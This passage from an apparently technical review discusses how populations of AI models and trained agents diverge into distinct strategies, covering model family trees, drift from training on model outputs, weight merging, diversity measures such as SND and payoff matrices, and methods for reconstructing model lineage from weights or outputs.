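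The trees link models related by fine-tuning, adapters, merging or quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. They include only relationships that developers recorded. Laufer and colleagues compared related models using only the fine-tuning links, and measured how much the terms in two models' catalogue entries overlapped.

Members of the same family had more similar entries than models paired at random. Siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) were more alike than parent and child. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If two children each independently lost a random tenth of their parent's traits, each would keep 90 per cent of them, but the two would share only about 81 per cent. Siblings can resemble each other more than they resemble their parent if they tend to change in the same way.

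The changes did have a consistent direction:

- **Licences.** Children had a different licence from their parent in about 15 per cent of cases. They tended to move from restrictive or commercial licences to more permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms.
- **Languages.** Parents often listed many languages, while their children tended to list only a few, most often English.
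- **Tasks.** The listed task changed in 23 per cent of cases. In 95 per cent of these changes, it moved in the same direction along a single ordering, which began with tasks such as filling in missing words and ended with classification and reinforcement learning.

Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drifts", but they are the opposite of drift in population genetics, which has no preferred direction.

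These traits mostly describe a model's catalogue entry rather than its behaviour. A new licence does not change a model's answers, and a model may still understand languages that its entry no longer lists. Some of the resemblance between siblings may also come from documentation software. About 30 per cent of derived models had documentation containing phrases such as "automatically generated", so two unrelated developers who used the same tool could produce similar entries.

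### Being chosen as a parent

When a developer fine-tunes a published model, the parent remains available alongside the modified copy. The copy inherits the parent's weights and can have descendants of its own. Models that developers choose more often leave more descendants, so choosing a parent is closer to reproduction than a gradient step is.

Models vary greatly in how many descendants they have. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 children, five fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Only two of the 18 had children, and one of them had many more descendants than the other. Across the site, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links and about 120 million pairs of siblings. By these counts, the average fine-tuned model has roughly 1,250 siblings, so a few very popular parents must produce a large share of the children.

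Developers could in principle maintain a split by building on whatever type of model was scarce, since rare types would then leave more descendants. If developers copied one another's choices instead, common types would gain. The family trees show which models became parents, but not whether rarity helped. Unlike the bacteria in the flask, an unpopular model stays on the website rather than dying out, though its share of the total shrinks.

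### Losing a rare behaviour by chance

A developer can also train a new model on an older model's outputs. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares this process with inheritance in a finite population. In his simplest model, a parent produces each of many possible outputs with some probability. The developer draws n outputs, and the child's probabilities equal the frequencies in that sample.

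As Gilestro defines it, copying exactly matches the Wright-Fisher model, a standard description of drift in which each generation is a random sample of the previous one. The "individuals" in his comparison are training examples, not models, so the equations describe variety within a model.

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 1 per cent of its outputs, and each new model learns from 200 outputs of the previous one. The first sample contains two examples of the behaviour on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Once the behaviour has disappeared, no later model can learn it from the model before it.

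| Generations | Chance that the behaviour has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 5 | about 53% |
| 10 | about 70% |

When many separate lineages start from the same model, the behaviour's average frequency across them stays at 1 per cent, because sampling favours neither its loss nor its spread. Eventually, though, about 99 lineages in 100 never show the behaviour, and the remaining one always does. The lineages have split into two distinct groups, although payoffs did not cause the split. If a developer restored the behaviour to 50 per cent in each lineage, it would eventually take over in about half of them and disappear from the rest.

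Real data can prevent this loss. Gilestro measures variety as the chance that two outputs differ. If each generation also learns from m real examples, and these are a small part of its training data, the variety within a model settles at about

2m / (2m + 1)

of the variety in the real data. One real example per generation keeps two-thirds of it and ten keep about 95 per cent, however many generated examples the developer adds. A particular rare behaviour needs more. Ten real examples include at least one case of a 1 per cent behaviour only about a tenth of the time.

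If every lineage draws on the same real data, using more of it increases variety within each lineage and makes the lineages more alike. The share of total variety that lies between lineages, which population geneticists call the fixation index, is 1/(2m + 1), where m is the number of real examples per generation. It is one-third with one real example and about 5 per cent with ten.

Trained networks departed from the exact model in two ways. Networks that generated sequences gave some probability to outputs absent from their training data, so they lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. It began with thirty kinds of handwritten digit and produced only one within fifteen generations, but kept all thirty when about 10 per cent of its training data was real. Unlike drift, a consistent bias toward common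 outputs would tend to push separate lineages in the same direction.

### Combining parents

Training one child on the outputs of several parents does not protect a rare behaviour if the developer simply mixes those outputs. Suppose one of two parents shows the behaviour in 1 per cent of its outputs and the other never does. A child trained on one parent chosen at random has a 50 per cent chance of getting the parent with the behaviour, while a child trained on an equal mixture is certain to learn from that parent but has the behaviour in only 0.5 per cent of its training data. Gilestro proves that for very rare behaviours these effects cancel, so the behaviour is equally likely to survive either way.

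Merging combines models by averaging their weights. Gilestro trained three adapters on one small base model, each for a different family of puzzles or arithmetic. The merged model scored 0.65 overall, compared with 0.59 for the best single adapter. On harder tasks with a larger base model, the merged model scored 0.41, the same as the best single adapter. Routing, which sends each question to the adapter trained for it, scored 0.50 on those tasks and also keeps the adapters distinct.

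Gilestro found that repeated merging reduced accuracy. The study followed three lineages for six generations, with each lineage learning a new skill every generation. Lineages that merged with one another every time fell to an accuracy of 0.27, while those that never merged reached 0.80. Lineages that could skip a merge when the unchanged parent scored higher reached 0.79, and by the last generation they skipped every proposed merge.

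Merging two language models failed when they had learned conflicting conventions. Gilestro taught the models to sort lists in opposite directions when a question did not specify one. At full conflict, the merged model scored between 0.02 and 0.16 on those questions, while each original model scored 0.23 to 0.25 under its own convention. Image classifiers trained on different classes, with no conflicting labels, merged well even after 6.4 times as much further training as the base model had received. Each scored about 0.50 alone, and the model made by averaging them scored 0.955.

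In Dieckmann and Doebeli's model, intermediate offspring prevent a split. Conflicting conventions could remove that obstacle among models if developers rejected the failed intermediates. In the six-generation experiment, however, the timing of the collapse and the refusals did not depend on when the lineages learned conflicting conventions. In Gilestro's trained networks, incompatibility appeared only when he taught the models to disagree.

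## How a split is detected

Gilestro knew which of his models followed conflicting conventions because he had taught them those conventions. Researchers usually have a set of trained policies but no record of which conventions each one learned. The checks are easiest to run in order of increasing effort: whether the policies behave differently, whether the differences form groups, whether they affect payoffs, whether they last, and where they came from.

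### Choosing the situations

A fair comparison tests both policies in the same situation, because a footballer standing in its own goal may be a goalkeeper or may have started the match there. In their football experiments, Bettini and colleagues therefore calculated what each player's teammates would have done in its position. When they did this with one goalkeeper's policy, it still headed for its own goal from the other players' positions.

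Policies should be compared in situations that occur in training, because a network's output elsewhere may be arbitrary. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025), in *System Neural Diversity*, record what every agent observes as the team acts, then evaluate every policy on all the observations. But in football, an agent that never leaves its goal area has little experience of the far end of the pitch, so part of its measured difference from a striker may be untrained behaviour. Measuring the difference separately for situations that both agents visit helps show how much.

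An average over many situations can hide a difference that matters. In one task, two linked robots of different sizes had to cross a wall with one large gap and one small one. They had to behave differently to line up with the gaps, but could behave alike for the rest of the route. As they learned this, their average difference fell, although they still had different roles. A falling average therefore does not by itself show that groups have merged. The average can also fall because the team now visits different places, and measuring it on the same stored set of situations throughout training avoids this problem.

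### Measuring the distances

In each situation, a policy gives a probability distribution over actions. Bettini and colleagues compare two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. For two bell curves of equal width, it is the distance between their centres. The behavioural distance d(i, j) between agents i and j is the average of this quantity over the chosen situations. System Neural Diversity (SND) is then the mean over all pairs of the n agents:

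SND = [2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ_{i<j} d(i, j).

Hawk-Dove has only one situation and two actions. Total variation is a suitable distance for discrete actions, and here it is the difference between two members' probabilities of playing Hawk. The table gives the SND of the three populations with equal averages and of a fourth that shares their average.

| Population | SND, very many members | SND, ten members | Separate groups |
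|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays Hawk half the time | 0 | 0 | None |
| Half always Hawk, half always Dove | 0.50 | 0.56 | Two |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 | None |
| Half play Hawk 1/6 of the time, half 5/6 | 0.33 | 0.37 | Two |

An SND of zero rules out a split in the chosen situations, but a positive value does not show that there is one. In a large population, policies spread evenly from 0 to 1 have the same SND as two tight, equal-sized groups at 1/6 and 5/6.

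The SND also depends on the size of the population. Bettini and colleagues trained teams in which half the agents had to reach one goal and half another. The SND fell from 1.49 with two agents to 0.81 with eight, although every team had two strategies. The rarer a strategy is, the less it raises the SND. If one agent in five is at distance x from four identical teammates, the SND is 0.4x, but with one such agent in a hundred, it is only 0.02x. The full table of pairwise distances shows such an agent immediately, which is how the goalkeeper stood out in the football experiments.

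The SND of those football teams was also partly a design choice, because the training program rescaled each player's individual component until the average distance matched a target. The average therefore can't show whether payoffs favoured differences between players. The pattern of distances is more informative, because many different patterns could reach the same target, such as one goalkeeper far from four similar players.

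Calculating every distance takes a lot of computation in large populations. The 200,000 learners that Bouteiller and colleagues simulated form about 20 billion pairs. *Graph-SND* (2026) shows that a random sample of pairs can give an unbiased estimate of the SND. Sampling members and measuring all the distances among them is a better way to look for groups. A sample of 300 members has about a 5 per cent chance of missing a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population.

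### Groups or a continuous spread

Before looking for groups, a researcher needs a noise floor, the distance that appears between policies with no relevant difference. Limited observation is one source of noise. Two identical policies that choose each of two actions half the time will appear to differ by 0.18 on average if each is watched for ten plays, and by about 0.02 if each is watched for a thousand. Reading the action probabilities directly from the network, as Bettini and colleagues do, removes this source of noise.

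Noise in training can make policies differ, and a control population can measure by how much. Bettini and colleagues trained four agents with separate networks to reach goals. Over five seeds, agents with the same goal still differed by 0.07 to 0.15 on average, while agents with different goals differed by 1.33 to 1.49. A distance of 0.1 in that task is therefore not evidence of distinct strategies. The control population must be trained on a task that gives the agents no reason to differ. A game such as Hanabi is unsuitable because agents trained from different seeds can learn different conventions, which are real differences in strategy.

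Clustering then sorts the members into groups. A simple method puts two members in the same group if the distance between them is below some threshold, or if a chain of such distances connects them. The result depends on the threshold, so it is best to try all possible thresholds. Committed Hawks and Doves form two groups at every threshold between 0 and 1. A hundred members spread evenly from 0 to 1 form a hundred groups at thresholds below about 0.01 and a single group above it.

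Hierarchic Social Entropy, an older measure by Balch (2000), combines the results from all thresholds into one number. Bettini and colleagues found that it rose from 1.51 for two agents with different goals to 5.21 for eight agents with eight goals, while SND stayed near 1.45. The two measures therefore complement each other, but neither directly shows where the gaps are.

Real policies are rarely so evenly spaced, and random spacing always leaves some gaps. The test is whether the observed gap is wider than one continuous cloud would produce:

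1. Cluster the real population and record the width of the gap between groups.
2. Generate many artificial populations of the same size from a single cloud with the same overall shape.
3. Cluster each of them by the same method, including the choice of threshold or number of groups.
4. Count how often an artificial population has a gap at least as wide as the real one.

The shape of the cloud matters because many clustering methods will cut a long, narrow cloud in two.

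Wide gaps between policies are common by chance when a population is small. If four policies fall at random between 0 and 1, there is a 19 per cent chance that two neighbours are more than 0.5 apart. With ten policies, the chance is below 1 per cent. Even groups named in advance are hard to confirm in a small population. Four policies can form two pairs in only three ways, so a test that shuffles the group labels cannot give a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme by chance) below one-third.

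Measuring many features of behaviour can hide a split. Suppose two groups differ by 1 on one feature, and members also vary at random on other features with a standard deviation of 0.5. With two of these other features, the typical distance is 1.00 between members of the same group and 1.41 between members of different groups. With a hundred, the distances are 7.07 and 7.14, so distance barely distinguishes the groups. Searching the features one at a time can instead suggest a split where none exists, since 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false discovery.

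Groups chosen after looking at the data will pass a test meant for groups fixed in advance, even if the population has no gap where it was divided. For example, cutting the evenly spread population of 100 at p = 1/2 gives two halves whose averages differ by about 17 standard errors, which would be overwhelming evidence by an ordinary significance test. Repeating the measurement in new situations would not correct the mistake, because the two halves do have different averages. Comparing the population with a continuous cloud does correct it, because the artificial populations are cut in the same way.

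Copied policies make a population seem larger than it is. If population-based training copied one adapter four times a few steps ago, the copies will cluster tightly, but they are closer to one observation than to four. Repeating the whole training run gives better evidence because each run counts as one observation.

### Whether the difference matters

A large behavioural distance between policies does not necessarily mean that their differences help with the task. In the version of the football game where players could kick the ball, teams with no limit on their diversity became extremely diverse and failed.

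A difference between policies can be useful even when their rewards are equal. Bettini and colleagues trained pairs of identical robots to carry an off-centre load through a gap. Pairs with shared and separate networks both reached the maximum reward, but those with separate networks had higher System Neural Diversity (SND). When the researchers added noise to the robots' observations, the pair with separate networks coped better. They tested policies that had finished training, over 50 episodes at each noise level, so the result is better evidence about those policies than about how often separate networks would give this advantage.

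In competitive games, a payoff matrix gives a more direct test. The researcher plays every policy against every other and records the average margin for each pair. A policy's rating is the average of its margins, including a 0 for playing itself. If only strength matters, the margin between two policies equals the difference between their ratings. If the recorded margin differs from this, that is evidence that the result depends on how the two strategies interact. The table shows three examples with policies A, B and C.

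| | Strength only | Strategy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's margin against B | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| B's margin against C | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| A's margin against C | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Ratings of A, B, C | +1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Remainders, in the same order | 0, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1 | +1, +1, −1 |
| Effective diversity | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

Ratings alone, which are the main evidence for specialisation in PopuLoRA, are identical in the "strength only" and "both" columns.

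Garnelo and colleagues use effective diversity, the measure in the last row. It averages the winning margins among the policies, counting losses as zero and weighting each policy by its share in the equilibrium mixture. If one policy beats all the others, it makes up the whole mixture and the score is zero. The measure therefore shows whether the population has several useful ways to win, but it can miss a real difference between strategies. In the "both" column, C loses to A by 1 instead of the 2 that the ratings predict, but effective diversity is zero because A still beats every other policy.

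Win rates can't exceed 100 per cent, so a very strong policy's results level off near that limit. This creates a remainder even when only strength matters. Converting win rates to a rating scale such as the one used in chess avoids the problem. The estimates also need enough matches, since a win rate from 100 matches has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

The matrix has to be read differently when policies cooperate. Two policies that always choose different actions have a distance of 1. In the lever game, each earns 1 with a copy of itself and 0 with the other, so their conventions are incompatible. In the taxi game with rewards of 1 and 0, each earns 0 with a copy of itself and 1 with the other, so their roles are complementary. The SND is the same in both games, but the difference raises payoffs only in the taxi game.

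Cross-play between separately trained partners detects such conventions, as it did in Hanabi. When the partners' self-play scores differ, it helps to compare each cross-play score with both, because a weak partner can also lower the score.

Swapping two members' roles shows whether they are interchangeable; the pair in *Stronger-MAS* were not. Running each member alone shows whether it lacks the other's skills. In Overcooked, each of the two cooks had the other's skills. Another control is to replace one member with a copy of another. If a team does just as well when a second striker replaces its goalkeeper, the goalkeeper's distinct behaviour has little value in the matches tested.

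### Whether the difference lasts

Continuing to train the policies is the simplest test of whether a difference lasts, but a difference can pass this test even when it does not increase reward. Bettini and colleagues trained two simulated robots to move north together, where one could shield the other from wind. There was no wind for the first 100 rounds of training, and the robots behaved almost alike. Wind then blew for 300 rounds, and robots with separate networks learned to travel one behind the other. They kept this formation for the next 200 rounds, although the wind had stopped and the formation no longer had a significant effect on reward.

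Bettini and colleagues call this "latent resilience" because the robots could use the formation at once when the wind returned. But training probably wasn't maintaining the formation while there was no wind. The researchers could have checked by moving the robots partly out of formation during that period and seeing whether training restored it.

The length of the test should depend on how quickly the policies can change, since near-certain softmax policies barely change during training. A control run can measure this by rewarding members of one group for adopting the other group's strategy. If they take 5,000 steps to switch, a difference that survives another 1,000 steps of ordinary training is little evidence of a lasting split.

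A disturbance test moves a member part of the way towards the other group, then resumes training to see whether it returns. The change must affect behaviour, because altering weights that don't influence actions tests nothing. Undisturbed members serve as controls for drift. A member that moves at random has about an even chance of moving back towards its own group, so one return is weak evidence, but five out of five would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. The test should include disturbances that leave the population's average unchanged, because the payoffs of Hawk-Dove do not correct those.

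Removing a whole group is a harder test, because training has to create the missing strategy again. Suppose a researcher replaces all the Doves with copies of a Hawk, so that every learner plays Hawk with probability 0.99. Dove is then the better action, but softmax learners take about 50 units of time just to lower that probability to 0.90. If their policies and opponents are all identical, they move together towards playing each action half the time. The overall share of Hawk recovers without the Doves coming back, so the researcher has to check for the group itself.

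A removed group may stay absent even if payoffs had protected it against small disturbances, as they do for separately trained variants at different peaks of reward. A group may also return because part of the training program is designed to restore variety, as in Habitats. Repeating the test with that part switched off shows whether payoffs alone can bring the group back.

### A rare member of each group

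A researcher can test for mutual invasibility by introducing a few members of each type into a population of the other. In Hawk-Dove, a rare Hawk among Doves scores 2 while the Doves score 1, and a rare Dove among Hawks scores 0 while the Hawks score −1, so each type can invade the other.

The population must be large enough for one member to be rare. In a group of four that all meet equally often, a lone Dove earns 0 against three Hawks. Each Hawk meets two other Hawks and the Dove, so it also averages (−1 − 1 + 2)/3 = 0. The Dove loses its advantage because it is already a quarter of the population.

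Learners that do not reproduce have no growth rate, so for them the test has to measure how the rare member's policy changes:

1. Place one trained member of group X among members of group Y, and freeze the others.
2. Move it slightly towards Y's strategy, then let it train. If it returns to X's strategy, its own reward supports that strategy in this population.
3. Let the others train as well, and check whether they stay where they are, move towards X or move away.
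4. Repeat with a member of Y among members of X.

Without the small displacement in the second step, slow learning could look like support from payoffs.

The rare member's payoff is still worth recording because it shows what would happen if the trainer started copying successful policies. In the influencer's game, for example, copying would tend to even out the unequal groups that gradient learners leave in place. The growth test therefore suits populations with copying, the policy test suits populations of learners, and population-based training needs both.

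### Cycles that look like groups

A single snapshot can show clear groups in a population whose members keep changing strategy. Garnelo and colleagues trained two populations of 15 agents on a small game with three winning strategies and plotted each agent's path. Some agents moved through the strategies together when every agent trained against all the others, but they moved independently when each trained only against itself.

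Suppose 15 agents cycle independently through three strategies and spend most of their time close to one or another of them. A snapshot at any moment will show three groups of about five, but the members of each group will change between snapshots. Even the test for whether the agents form separate groups rather than a continuous cloud would be positive each time.

Tracking individual agents shows whether they stay in their groups or cycle between them. With three equal groups, about a third of the agents would be in the same group in two snapshots by chance, but nearly all of them would be if the groups were stable. The snapshots should be at irregular intervals, because if the interval equaled one full cycle, every agent would be back in its original group and the groups would seem permanent.

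Agents that cycle through strategies may still suit a developer who only needs several strategies in use, but each agent's final role depends on when training stops.

### Inherited similarity and independent convergence

Policies in the same group may have inherited their strategy from one ancestor or arrived at it independently. Independent arrivals are stronger evidence that payoffs or data favour the strategy, but behaviour alone can't show which happened. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares language models by their outputs, using 250 runs of each model, and can find similarities between models that share no weights. It presents these similarities as hypotheses about ancestry to check later.

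Weights give more direct evidence. The hidden units in a network's layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, as long as their connections move with them. Their order therefore depends on the random starting weights, and ordinary fine-tuning preserves it. Unit 17 in one model will usually resemble unit 17 in another if the two have a common ancestor, but its closest match could be anywhere in the layer if they started independently.

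*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test that gives exact p-values regardless of the models' training data. Among 210 pairs of models, the test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had trained on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text) after splitting from its parent. Someone could hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling the model's hidden units. A second version matches the units first, so it is robust to shuffling, but its p-values are not exact.

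Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare networks using a quantity that shuffling does not change. They multiply the weight matrices in each block, remove a component that independently trained networks also develop, and compare what remains. On small language models, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, and models trained from scratch to imitate another model's outputs counted as unrelated. The test set had 45 pairs but only three independent starting models, so the perfect result is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests. The method also requires compatible architectures and does not show which model came first.

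For many trained populations, a family tree is more useful than a yes-or-no test of common ancestry, because it shows which variants descend from which. A developer with fifty adapters on one base model, for example, already knows that they share an ancestor. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes an early method, which links the models whose weights are closest and then finds the best directed tree.

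Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, build such trees without access to the weights. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability that a model gives to the correct answers in its training data, and the model's descendants inherit part of this rise. Relative to its true parent, a model should therefore show a rise on just one task. They tested two versions on 25 trees of seven or nine models:

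| Method | Correct parents, using training examples | Correct parents, using new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compare sets of learned tasks | 84% | 50% |
| Find the best tree as a whole | 74% | 56% |
| Link models with similar outputs | 62% | 51% |
| Assume that the base model is every model's parent | 32% | 32% |

Access to the weights still helps a great deal. When Ogawa and colleagues linked models by the distance between their weights, they recovered every parent-child link, but not which model was the parent. All these results come from favourable conditions. The researchers knew the base model and the full list of tasks, no model was missing, and none had two parents, as a merged adapter would.

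In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) use both weights and behaviour to test whether one model descends from another. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's, build a third model from the difference, and check whether the responses of the child and the third model together account for the parent's. In two families of language models, the method detected 97 and 99 per cent of true relationships and wrongly linked 2 and 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. Fifty unrelated models form 1,225 pairs, so these rates would produce roughly 12 to 25 false links.

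The signal also weakens with each generation. In one family of image classifiers, typical similarity scores were 0.83 to 0.88 for parent and child, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparent and grandchild, and below 0.20 for unrelated models. The method must be trained on known parent-child pairs, and heavy pruning (deleting some of a model's weights) reduces its accuracy. With an extra step, it linked 76 per cent of good imitations to the original model. Zhu and colleagues would count those imitations as independent, so the two methods can give different results without either being wrong.

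To find out whether two policies inherited a behaviour, a researcher has to test their common ancestor, because a family tree doesn't show which behaviours were inherited. This is usually possible when the base model or earlier checkpoints are still available. If the ancestor already behaved the same way, inheritance is the simplest explanation. If it did not, and neither descendant learned from the other, the two probably converged after they separated. Similar data may have caused this, so convergence alone does not show that payoffs maintain the behaviour.

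### What each test can establish

| Test | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Average behavioural distance | Members act differently in the chosen situations | That there are separate groups |
| Clustering against one continuous cloud | The gap is wider than such a cloud would normally produce | That the gap affects payoffs or will last |
| Payoff matrix | Differences in strength do not explain all the results | That training will preserve the strategies |
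| Cross-play | Separately trained partners have incompatible conventions | That the conventions would survive joint training |
| Role swaps and solo runs | Members are not interchangeable, or lack each other's skills | That identical agents divided the work themselves |
| Continued training | The difference lasts for the period tested | That payoffs, and not slow learning, preserve it |
| Small disturbances | Training restores members to their strategies | That a lost group would form again |
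| Removal of a group | Training can recreate the missing strategy | If it stays absent, that nothing maintained it before |
| A rare member of each group | Each strategy can persist or grow among the other | That a uniform population would split by small steps |
| Repeated snapshots of known members | Members keep their strategies or exchange them | Why they do so |
| Ancestry inferred from weights | Models share inherited weights | Which behaviours they inherited |
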